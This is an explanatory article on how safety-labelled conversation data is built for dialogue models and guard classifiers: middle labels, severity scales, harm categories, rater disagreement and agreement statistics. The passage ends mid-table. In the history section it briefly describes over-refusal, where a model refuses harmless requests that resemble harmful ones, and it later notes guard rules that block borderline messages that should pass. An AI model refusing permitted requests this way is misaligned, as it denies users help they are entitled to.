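# Neutral and ambiguous labels in safety fine-tuning of dialogue models

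## What neutral and ambiguous labels are and where they enter training

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to what a user has written so far in a conversation. Developers usually train one on a very large body of general text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the job. Safety fine-tuning uses examples meant to keep the model from insulting people, encouraging harm or explaining how to do it. Each example is a piece of conversation that a paid rater, or increasingly another model, has given a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

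Many conversations don't fit well under either "safe" or "unsafe". A reply may decline to take a side, raters may disagree about it, or the same words may reasonably get different labels for a homework app for teenagers and for a general assistant. Terms like "neutral", "borderline" and "controversial" can cover any of these cases, but the cases need different treatment, and a team that handles them all alike can spoil its data. The right treatment also depends on what kind of model the data will train.

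### One conversation, two kinds of model

In an invented example, a user writes, "My flatmate keeps drinking my milk, so I'm going to put laxatives in it." The model replies, "How long has this been going on?" A rater reads both messages and labels the reply. The resulting record has a context, a reply and a label, and can be used to train two quite different models.

In training, a generator, the model that writes replies, receives the context, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to make the recorded reply more probable, one token, or word piece, at a time. The loss, which the algorithm tries to reduce, is −Σ log p(next token | context, reply so far). This formula doesn't include the safety label, which affects training earlier, when the developer decides what to do with the record. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues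 (2020) at Facebook AI Research tried several options. They deleted examples that a safety classifier flagged, or kept them and added a marker, Safe or Unsafe, to the input, then always set the marker to Safe once the model was in use. They also tried keeping the context and replacing the recorded reply with a change of subject. If the classifier flags the milk conversation, deletion removes it from the generator's training data, while replacement teaches the generator to answer talk of laxatives with an offer to discuss something else.

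The Safe/Unsafe marker is a control label, a token or learned vector that marks an attribute of the reply during training. The operator sets the label at generation. Controllability is how reliably setting it changes the intended attribute without changing others. A prefix is one form of control label, a short run of trained vectors placed before the input. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every parameter, so the developer ends up with a full copy of the model for each task. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) froze the model and trained only the prefix, which had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. The model processes the prefix vectors as if they were words, although they don't correspond to real words.

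A guard model is a classifier that predicts whether a user's request or a model's reply is safe. It takes the context and the reply as input and is trained to predict the rater's label. Xu and colleagues used such a classifier alongside their generator to check both the user's messages and the generator's own. When the classifier detected a problem, the system gave a stock reply.

The same neutral reply can help train one model and hurt another. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, trained prefixes to stop a generator from siding with offensive users. They used threads that Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had labelled for offensiveness and agreement in *Just Say No*. In preliminary experiments, discarding the neutral replies produced better prefixes than merging them with the disagreeing ones. Qian and Yan kept the neutral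 replies for their offensive-language classifier, which performed better with them. This is probably because a prefix for "does not support the user" needs clear examples of that stance, while an offensiveness classifier can learn from any text that is clearly offensive or inoffensive, whatever its stance.

### What lies between safe and unsafe

Stance is whether a reply agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral towards an earlier message. "How long has this been going on?" neither backs the laxative plan nor opposes it, so it gets a neutral label. The label describes the reply and doesn't mean the rater was unsure; every rater might agree on it. It also doesn't show whether the reply is safe. A reply that stated a laxative dose without comment would be just as neutral, and nearly everyone would call it unsafe. A label of agreement doesn't show whether a reply is safe either, unless one also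 reads the context. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, give the example "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless alone and cruel as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

Disagreement between raters is a fact about the people judging. Suppose ten raters consider whether the milk reply is safe, and six say yes while four say no because it ignores a plan to drug someone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several sources of such disagreement, and any of them could explain this split. Some of the four may have judged the user's message instead of the reply, which is an operational failure and calls for better rater training. The instructions may forbid "supporting" harm without saying whether a sympathetic question counts, in which case they should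 be rewritten. Or the raters may understand the task and still differ about whether silence about such a plan is acceptable. Rewording the instructions can't settle that last dispute without taking a side, so Oesterling and colleagues regard the line between unclear wording and differing values as blurry.

To train on the example, a team has to turn the ten judgments into a target. A gold label is the single label an example gets after the team combines its raters' judgments. By majority vote, the milk reply is labeled "safe" and the four "unsafe" judgments are dropped. A soft label keeps the proportions, here 60% safe and 40% unsafe. The choice of label affects what a guard model learns. If the model gives probability p to "safe", the gold label yields a loss of −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. The soft label yields −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6.

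A label can also vary with the policy, even when no rater hesitates. Suppose a general assistant's policy forbids encouraging or assisting harm. The milk reply does neither, so it is safe. A service for teenagers might require every reply to discourage a stated plan to hurt someone, which would make the same reply unsafe. Ten careful raters could be unanimous under each policy, but if a team pooled the two sets of labels, it would get an even split that looks like rater uncertainty.

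A conventional guard model never receives the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers label thousands of examples under a written policy, and the classifier has to infer the rules from those examples alone. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as input along with the content, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

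An ambiguous example is one to which informed raters, or reasonable safety policies, give different labels. The milk reply is both neutral and ambiguous, but a reply can easily be one without the other. For example, "What colour?" in answer to a user who is painting the kitchen is neutral and plainly safe. Some teams give ambiguous examples a middle label between safe and unsafe, called "borderline" in some datasets and "controversial" in others.

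### Counting examples and scoring a guard model

Class balance is the proportion of each label in the training data. Unsafe examples are usually the rare class, and a team can make them count for more in several ways. With 900 safe replies and 100 unsafe ones, oversampling repeats each unsafe reply until it appears nine times. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on each unsafe reply by nine. Over one pass through the data, both methods give the unsafe class the same total weight. A team can also downsample by discarding part of the common class. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, recommends downsampling the common class and then giving the remaining examples in that class extra weight. Increasing the weight of the rare class is simpler, but it can bias the model's predictions more.

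The balance of safe and unsafe replies in the test data also affects the scores. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the guard model flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* warns against using plain accuracy on unbalanced data. If nine replies in ten are safe, a classifier that labels every reply safe is 90% accurate but flags none of the unsafe ones.

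F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe replies. For example, a guard model that catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will have different F1 scores on sets of 10,000 replies with different mixes.

| Unsafe share of the test data | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 80% | 24% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 80% | 71% |
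| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% | 80% | 85% |

The model is the same in every row. All three mixes are close to ones that researchers have actually worked with.

### Where the 9:1 mix came from

Early work on dialogue safety used two labels. Dinan and colleagues called a message offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, and safe otherwise. They trained a classifier, paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe, retrained it on those messages and repeated the cycle. Three rounds produced 3,000 messages. All of them were offensive because the workers were asked to write only offensive messages, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often people are offensive in conversation.

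A classifier also needs safe examples. Dinan and colleagues took these from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between strangers, and had two workers check each one. They added nine safe utterances for every offensive message, giving 21,600 safe and 2,400 offensive examples in the training set. They chose this ratio to mimic the Wikipedia Toxic Comments dataset, in which about 90% of comments were safe. They had trained their first classifier on that dataset, merging its six kinds of toxicity into one offensive class.

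The 9:1 mix in the Wikipedia data goes back to a decision about how many blocked users' comments to include. For the original collection, described in *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) first drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that 0.9% were personal attacks, too few to train on. They then added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the combined figure to 11.7%. Dinan and colleagues used a later version of the data with different classes, so the percentages measure slightly different things, but a tenth is far closer to the combined figure than to the random sample's 0.9%.

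The 9:1 ratio of safe to offensive examples was a sensible choice for testing whether a classifier can find something uncommon. On the Wikipedia data, Dinan and colleagues' simple word-averaging classifier reached an F1 of 94.8% when they weighted each class by its frequency, but only 71.4% on the offensive class, which was the score they preferred. But 9:1 isn't a natural rate that other datasets should match. A year later, Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots into bad replies and labelled both sides of the conversation. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and two thirds of those came from the humans, so that rate reflects the task people were paid to do.

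Xu and colleagues also asked the raters of unsafe replies to guess what share of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. These guesses give information about ambiguity, but the classifier the team trained still had two classes.

Safety data has since moved from small talk to assistants, where a harmful message is as likely to be a request for weapon-making instructions as an insult. This change brings another kind of error, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Labels have also become finer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that sorts requests and replies into safe, unsafe and "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode)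 or as safe (loose mode). On English requests, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis benchmark, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. The modes differ only in how they treat controversial content, so much of the apparent error on either benchmark is a difference over what counts as unsafe.

The Qwen Team also found that the mix of training examples shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training on twice as many safe as unsafe examples made the model more permissive than training on equal numbers, and some borderline cases went from unsafe to safe. The report's account of its later training pipeline describes the opposite, with the stricter model getting the extra safe examples, and does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, a team that copies the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an older dataset is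 also setting how tolerant its guard model will be.

Someone preparing data of this kind has to decide, roughly in this order:

1. how many safety labels to use, and whether a middle label is worth having;
2. how to turn raters' disagreement into a gold label or a soft one;
3. whether to drop the neutral examples, merge them with another class or keep them separate;
4. how to balance the classes, by oversampling or by weighting;
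5. how to check that a control label has not also picked up some other attribute of the replies;
6. how to mix harmful, harmless and borderline requests;
7. what response to train when the request itself is ambiguous.

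## Choosing between two safety labels and more

Before anyone rates an example, the team has to decide which answers raters can give. Most safety datasets use one of five schemes or a combination. The table shows each one applied to the user's message from the earlier conversation, "My flatmate keeps drinking my milk, so I'm going to put laxatives in it."

| Scheme | What a rater might record | Extra work | What it allows later | What it leaves out |
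|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Unsafe | None | Blocking or allowing the message | How bad it is, and why |
| Two labels and a middle one | Controversial | A second boundary to define | Switching borderline cases between safe and unsafe | Differences among borderline cases |
| Graded scale | Level 2 of 4 | A description of every level | A cut-off that moves with the policy | The kind of harm |
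| Harm categories | Unsafe: violence | A definition for each category, and rulings on overlaps | Separate rules and error counts for each harm | Severity within a category |
| Written criteria for each prompt | Reply gives a dose: no. Reply encourages the plan: no. | New criteria for every prompt | Seeing which rule a reply broke | Any prompt without criteria |

Some teams use a middle label for mild harm, and others use it for content that people dispute. The laxative plan is fairly mild, but hardly anyone would defend it. People running a history site and a children's app could reasonably disagree about a request for a graphic account of a massacre, which is far from mild. A team that doesn't tell its raters which meaning it intends will get a mixture of both.

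### The case for two labels

A guard model eventually has to let a message through or stop it. If the operator is going to turn every label into a yes or no, it is simplest to ask raters for the yes or no directly. They need only one definition and one boundary, and both classes are likely to have plenty of examples, whereas a middle class can have very few. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the shortage of controversial examples, in both human-labelled and synthetic data, among its main training problems.

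Finer labels can also be slow to produce. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 4,000 requests and replies, each with a risk category and one of five severity levels. Their professional annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch, and about 90 when correcting labels drafted by a language model. Each item needed two annotations, so at those rates the full set would take roughly 320 hours from scratch or 90 with drafts. The drafts agreed with the human labels only 70% of the time on requests and 63% on replies, so many still needed correcting. Ding and colleagues didn't time a two-label version, so it isn't clear how much time the finer scheme added.

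Classifiers are more reliable with coarse labels. *HarmThoughts* (2026) tests how well detectors find harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The detectors improved steadily as the scheme's 16 labels were merged into six, then three, then two. Every method did well with the final two labels, "harmful" and "safe".

For human raters the evidence is less one-sided. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, had six annotators rate 200 replies on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4, with at least three people on each reply. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

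κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yin and colleagues got a kappa of 0.53, which they describe as comparable to earlier results on two-label safety tasks. Raters can apparently use five levels about as consistently as two if each level has a careful description.

The same work provides some of the best evidence for using two labels, although its abstract claims that severity levels significantly improve detection. Yin and colleagues trained their guard model with and without the severity task. On public reply benchmarks, the model's average F1 for classifying replies as safe or unsafe was 84.1 with the task and 84.5 without it. On their own test set, the model caught 79.2% of unsafe replies with the task and 78.9% without it. If the operator only ever needs a yes or no under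 one policy, severity labels seem to add nothing.

A team can also benefit from fine distinctions without using them as labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose synthetic training data comes from a detailed list of harm subcategories, so that the examples cover each kind of harm. The training labels are only safe and unsafe, which limits labelling errors, and the developers can use the subcategories to find where the model fails.

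The drawback of using two labels is that switching to five levels later means rating everything again. If the data is first rated on five levels, a line of code can merge them into two.

### What the middle label did for Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard provides the most direct test of a middle label. It labels content "safe" or "unsafe" if that judgment holds in most scenarios, and "controversial" if the judgment depends on the context or the application. The report calls all three labels "severity levels", but it defines the middle one by dispute. To find controversial examples, the developers looked for cases where a stricter and a looser model disagreed. Qwen3Guard counts controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

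Suppose a test has 40 safe requests, 20 controversial ones and 40 unsafe ones, and a two-label model flags half of the controversial requests and gets everything else right. For a strict operator, who wants the 60 controversial and unsafe requests blocked, it catches 50 and its F1 is 91%. For a lenient operator, who wants only the 40 unsafe requests blocked, it flags ten too many and its F1 is 89%. A perfect three-label model would score 100% for either operator in the right mode but only 80% in the wrong one. The middle label lets the model suit either operator exactly, but choosing the wrong mode gives a lower F1 than the two-label compromise.

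The Qwen Team's comparison of its 4-billion-parameter model with and without the label follows much the same pattern. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column lists the higher score from the two modes for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, requests | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, requests | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
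| Aegis, requests | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 90.9 |
| Mean of all seven request benchmarks | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| HarmBench, replies | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| SafeRLHF, replies | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| Mean of all seven reply benchmarks | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

The two-label model scored between the two modes on ToxicChat and Aegis. The middle label helped much less on replies. The two-label model beat both modes on HarmBench and on the replies in *Aegis2.0* (2025). Strict mode had a slightly higher mean score on replies than the two-label model, but most of the difference came from a single benchmark of reasoning traces.

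The gain of 3.6 points on requests, from 85.8 to 89.4, depends on choosing the better mode separately for each benchmark. With the same mode on every benchmark, the middle label brings no gain on requests. The report's headline averages also use the better mode for each benchmark. On English requests, the largest model's reported F1 is 90.0, against 87.0 for its best competitor. With a single mode, its published scores average about 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both below that competitor's score.

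The report states that it takes the better mode. The comparison still has some value because some operators know which mode they need. For example, an operator running a service for teenagers wants strict mode. But a single switch can't express a policy that is strict about self-harm and relaxed about politics, and an operator with no clear policy has to guess. On ToxicChat and Aegis combined, an operator who guesses would have to pick the right mode slightly more than half the time to match the two-label model.

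Ding and colleagues later tested the largest Qwen3Guard model under policies they had defined in advance. They sorted content into five severity levels and created three policies by placing the cutoff between safe and unsafe at three points. On requests, the switch between strict and loose mode worked as intended. Under the strictest policy, strict mode scored 82.6 and loose mode 58.0. Under the most lenient policy, strict mode scored 54.8 and loose mode 66.7. On replies, loose mode did better under all three policies, so the switch didn't correspond to the strictness of the policy there.

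The Qwen Team has a plausible explanation for why the label matters more for requests than for replies. Some datasets allow a borderline request on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others block it before the model can reply. There is less room for disagreement once the model has replied.

### When a policy needs more than one cut-off

A graded scale replaces the strict/loose switch with an adjustable cut-off. The guard model in *FlexGuard* scores each item's risk from 0 to 100, and the operator blocks everything above 20, 40 or 60, depending on the policy. Yin and colleagues use levels instead of scores. For a question about building a bomb, the possible answers range from a refusal to a discussion of why bombs are illegal to detailed instructions with links to suppliers.

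Labeling harm by level lets a team later change where it draws the line between safe and unsafe. Yin and colleagues found that treating level 1 replies as unsafe in training improved results on their own test but worsened them on other benchmarks, perhaps because other policies allow such replies. They left that level out of the safe/unsafe training data. With only two labels, they would have had no easy way to find those examples.

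A two-label guard model outputs a probability that a message is unsafe, but this probability doesn't seem to work well as a severity scale. In Yin and colleagues' test, Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, gave unsafe replies an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every severity level. Training on yes/no labels rewards the model for being confident in its verdict, and a mildly unsafe reply gets the same label as a dangerous one.

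Ding and colleagues tuned the probability cut-off for each policy. For WildGuard, another two-label guard model, this lowered F1 on requests under the lenient policy from 60.0 to 59.2. Llama Guard 3 appeared to improve under the strict policy, from 48.3 to 66.7, but a model that flags everything would get the same score because half of that test set is unsafe under that policy.

They also checked whether the scale itself helps or whether the model needs new information about severity. The scores below are for requests, averaged over the three policies.

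- A model trained on safe/unsafe labels scored 64.3.
- Turning the same labels into random scores, low for safe and high for unsafe, gave 64.6.
- Scores from a language model that judged severity against written descriptions, adjusted to agree with the original labels, gave 77.9.
- Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores and categories gave 81.8.

Converting yes/no labels into numbers barely improved results. The improvement came from having a judge rate severity, although the judge also wrote out its reasons, which may have helped. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the test set and the training scores follow closely related descriptions of severity. On five public request benchmarks with fixed yes/no labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode. A severity scale is useful to operators whose policies change, but there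 is little evidence that it helps others.

### When the kind of harm matters

A medical service might allow detailed questions about drug doses but block questions about weapons. The operator needs harm categories for this, because neither a middle label nor a severity scale can separate the two kinds of question.

Categories can also improve the yes/no verdict. Annotators for *Aegis2.0* could write in a harm when no core category fitted, and the developers turned those notes into nine additional categories. Two models then learned from the same examples with the same safe/unsafe labels. The one whose instructions included the longer list was better at telling safe from unsafe, though adding examples of refusals made up some of the difference. Letting annotators write in what is missing is also a sensible way to find new categories, since it shows that real examples need them.

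The benefit depends on how the operator uses the categories. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model that predicts whether a message is safe or unsafe and also chooses among 14 harm categories. The paper tests a rule that flags a message if either prediction indicates harm. The rule raised average F1 on requests from 87.0 to 87.7. It helped most with plainly dangerous requests, adding 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, but lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI Moderation. Average F1 on replies stayed at 82.7. The rule can only add flags, so it catches more clear harm but also blocks more borderline messages that should have gone through.

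Some categories don't work at all. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a "harmful advice" category that failed across four families of models, with the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest. The models usually labelled such examples safe, because the advice looked harmless by itself, or assigned them to the illegal act the advice was about. Training a larger model wouldn't have helped, because the category overlapped with neighbouring categories. The paper's remedy is to limit the category to specialised advice and put everything else under the relevant act.

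A detailed list of harms can also make a guard model hard to adapt to other rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested safety models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Models specialised to a fixed list of harms adapted poorly to Bluesky's policy. Models designed to accept a new policy caught most of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

### Recording what the user wanted

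AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety) is a dataset whose raters used a finer scale than the models trained on it. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) built it from WildGuardMix, a large collection of labelled requests and replies, by selecting requests to which a group of classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six students marked the requests as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful, and wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to get. The median annotation took 57 seconds. Removing unusable items left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. For training, the researchers merged the four labels into safe and harmful.

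After merging, kappa was 0.55. If raters use the two labels equally often, that means they agree on about 78% of requests. This isn't bad for examples chosen for their difficulty. Ferrao and colleagues justify the merger by noting that most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours too, and merging turns a disagreement between them into a full disagreement between safe and harmful.

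The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of requests. Raters changed about 15% of all requests from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common among adversarial requests, in which the user hides the purpose behind a story or a role.

To see whether the new labels were better, the researchers trained models on the same requests with the same procedure, changing only the annotations. Average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. Adding the sentences about intent raised it to 0.822. Each gain is only 0.011 and could be partly luck, since the 95% confidence intervals in another of the paper's comparisons extend about 0.012 either side of each score. No model trained on the four-point scale, so the experiment can't show whether it was worth collecting.

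The intent sentences record what the rater thought the user was asking for, which classifiers often get wrong. A scale, even with extra points, records only how harmful the request seemed and how sure the rater was. One request in AIMS describes a sharpshooter in a lawless future and asks how to hit targets accurately in what turns out to be a video game. The rater's sentence describes it as a request for tips on aiming. The label "completely safe" is correct but doesn't show the model which part of the story to ignore.

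Models seem to benefit from learning the intent as well as the label. On validation data, a Llama model trained to write the intent before the label reached an F1 of 0.750, compared with 0.668 for one trained on labels alone. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the score was 0.818 when the reward depended on the label and 0.836 when it also depended on whether the stated intent matched the human one.

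The sentences describing the user's goal also help developers see what kind of mistake a model has made. If the model describes the goal wrongly, it has misread the request. Some models described the goal correctly and still gave the wrong label, apparently because of an alarming word in the request. Training on more disguised requests might help with misreading, while the second problem calls for training on harmless requests that contain alarming words.

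### Writing criteria for each prompt

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 3,489 prompts, each with its own rubric, or list of written criteria. A language model wrote the rubrics, each of which lists on average four or five specific harms that a reply might do, along with exemptions such as refusing or stating common knowledge. A reply is unsafe if it does any of these harms and no exemption applies. Eight further questions cover whether the reply is useful.

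For the milk message, a rubric might label a reply unsafe if it encourages the plan, suggests a dose or explains how to hide the taste, and exempt a reply that only explains why laxatives are dangerous. "How long has this been going on?" would then be labeled safe. A rater who thinks the reply should have discouraged the user would have to propose another criterion instead of disputing that one label.

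Li and colleagues compared rubrics with two simpler kinds of instruction: a generic request to judge safety, and a definition of the relevant harm label with examples of dangerous and permitted behaviour. Three language models judged 236 replies under each set of instructions, and the researchers measured how often the models' verdicts matched human ones.

| Judge | Generic instruction | Label definition | Rubric for the prompt |
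|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The label definitions made almost no difference. With them, Hy3 gave one fewer correct verdict out of 236 than with the generic instruction. The rubric produced 20 more correct verdicts than the definition. The judges also agreed more when given rubrics, with kappas between 0.83 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 for definitions. This is probably because each judge had to work out how a general definition applied to the case.

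Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage. The other two judges still scored between five and seven points higher with the rubrics than with the definitions, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. A more serious limitation is that the prompts in the test set are harmful by design, so the results don't show whether rubrics would help a judge recognise a harmless request.

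Rubrics are practical for a fixed test set, where the developers know every prompt and can reuse the criteria for each new model. A live guard model receives new requests, so another model would have to write the criteria as each request arrives, and the average rubric is about 4,000 characters long. Li and colleagues used rubrics only to evaluate replies, so it is unclear whether they would also make good training labels.

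### Deciding whether to add a label

An extra label is worth adding when the operator will act differently because of it and raters can apply it consistently. Otherwise, it mostly adds noise.

A team with one product and one settled policy should train on two labels. A middle label makes sense if the same guard model will serve both a strict product and a lenient one, and a graded scale makes sense if there are several policies or the policy is likely to change. Categories should follow the operator's rules, so two harms that always get the same treatment don't need separate labels unless the team wants to count the errors on each separately. For a generator, the label only determines what happens to a training reply, so a team that would either keep or delete every borderline reply has no use for a third class.

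A small pilot can test the second condition. Suppose two raters independently label 200 examples, and each marks 40 as controversial. By chance, they would both mark about eight of the same examples. If they overlap on 30, kappa for that label is 0.69, and the raters clearly understand the label in the same way. If they overlap on ten, kappa is 0.06, and the team should rewrite the definition or drop the label. Raw agreement would hide much of this failure, because the raters would still agree on 70% of the examples, nearly all of which neither had marked.

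When a team can't yet tell which policies it will need, a reasonable compromise is to collect finer labels for the difficult examples only and train on two labels. This keeps most of the annotation cheap and lets the team move the boundary between the two labels later.

Problems from choosing the wrong number of labels usually appear after training. If there are too few, a guard model blocks too much for one customer and too little for another, and no single cut-off suits both. If there are too many, the model keeps confusing the same two labels regardless of its size, and merging them improves its scores without changing how the operator handles any message.

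## Turning disagreement between raters into labels

Raters who use the same set of labels will still label some examples differently. The best way to combine their votes depends on why they disagreed. For example, if four out of ten raters misread the task, keeping their votes as a minority opinion trains the model on a mistake.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement: mistakes in applying the task, gaps in the policy and differing values. They looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. People often can't explain their own decisions accurately, so the researchers worked from the labels alone. They fitted each person's labels with a short list of rules, such as calling a reply unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. They then compared each list with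 rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the model replied safely. This was a mistake, because the task was to judge only the model's reply, and training the raters better should make it less common. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted both kinds of reply, but the policy didn't say whether they were good enough. Adding one sentence to the policy could fix this.

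Better instructions can't remove differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A team can require all raters to apply one view, but the model's users may be as divided as the raters.

The fitted rules show what a rater reacts to but not why, so they are a starting point for investigation. They also reproduce the labels imperfectly. When Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the labels of five language models, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels.

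### Two votes out of five

ToxiChat, the dataset that Baheti and colleagues built to study stance, is a good example of how votes become labels. (It is unrelated to the ToxicChat benchmark.) It contains 2,000 Reddit threads, half drawn at random and half from threads whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. The researchers added replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3. Five crowdworkers labelled each thread, marking every comment as offensive or safe and its stance towards each earlier comment as agree, disagree or neutral.

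ToxiChat's workers chose from four answers to the question about offence. The researchers later counted "Yes" and "Maybe" as offensive and "No" and "Not sure" as safe, much as the AIMS team merged four options into two. A worker who had no idea was therefore counted as voting "safe". The neutral stance was shown as "N/A", which a worker might also have picked for a reply that made no sense. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies were implausible in context, so the neutral label may cover some nonsensical replies as well as replies that take neither side.

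A comment's gold label was "offensive" if at least two of the five workers chose it, and the same rule applied to "agree". This is a lower bar than a majority, and the difference is large. Suppose each rater independently flags a comment with probability 0.3. The chance that at least two of five flag it is

1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.47

The chance that at least three do is only 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for other comments.

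| Chance that each rater flags the comment | Flagged by at least two of five | Flagged by at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 70% | 97% | 84% |

A rule that labels a comment offensive when at least two of five raters flag it suits a team that wants to catch offence many people miss. Its labels are least consistent for comments that about 30% of people would flag. Two such comments will get opposite gold labels about half the time. Under a majority rule, this happens to comments that half of people would flag. Changing the threshold changes which comments get unreliable labels, and a team can see the effect by looking for near-duplicates with different labels in its own data.

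The calculation assumes that raters err independently. When several of them misread the task in the same way, their errors are correlated, and no threshold corrects them.

### Agreement when most labels are neutral

Two ToxiChat workers gave the same stance label 85.1% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does and works with any number of raters, was only 0.22:

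α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The two figures are compatible because most replies take no side. ToxiChat has roughly one agreeing label for every ten neutral ones, and one disagreeing label for every 40. Out of 45 labels, then, about 40 are neutral, four agree and one disagrees. Two people who picked labels at random in those proportions would match with probability

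(40/45)² + (4/45)² + (1/45)² ≈ 0.80

Chance alone would produce about 20% disagreement. The workers disagreed 14.9% of the time, so alpha is about 1 − 0.149/0.20, or 0.26. That is close to the reported value, given that the ratios are rounded and describe the final labels instead of individual votes.

Raw agreement can rank two tasks in the wrong order. The workers agreed 82.8% of the time on offence, slightly less than on stance, but alpha was higher, at 0.42, because offensive votes were more common and chance agreement was therefore only about 70%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that raw agreement between language models used as safety judges is also much higher than corrected agreement when one class dominates.

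With an alpha of 0.22 for stance, when one worker saw agreement or disagreement in a reply, a second worker did so only about a third of the time. In 100 pairs of votes, about 22 of the 200 votes take a side. About 15 pairs disagree, nearly all because one vote takes a side and the other is neutral, so only about seven of the 22 votes are paired with another that takes a side. This low agreement may be why Baheti and colleagues accepted two votes out of five, since a majority rule would have turned many of the agreeing replies into neutral ones.

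They also checked the combined labels against those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads, and got an F1 of 0.91 for offence and 0.94 for stance. The stance check is weaker than it looks, because 40 typical ToxiChat threads, with about six stance labels each, would contain only about 22 cases of agreement and five or six of disagreement.

Some of the disagreement came from the text being rated. Alpha for stance was 0.26 on comments by people and 0.18 on replies by the chatbots, which were more often incoherent. Removing incoherent replies before rating is an easy way to improve agreement.

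### Four ways to record a disputed example

Raters will still disagree on some examples after a team has corrected the mistakes and filled the gaps in its policy. The table shows ways to handle the milk reply, which six out of ten raters called safe.

| Choice | Training label | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | Raters make occasional slips | A consistent minority view disappears |
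| Removal | None | The example is garbled, or nobody can say what the policy requires | The model never sees hard cases |
| Soft label | 60% safe, 40% unsafe | Many informed raters hold different views | Raters' mistakes become part of the target |
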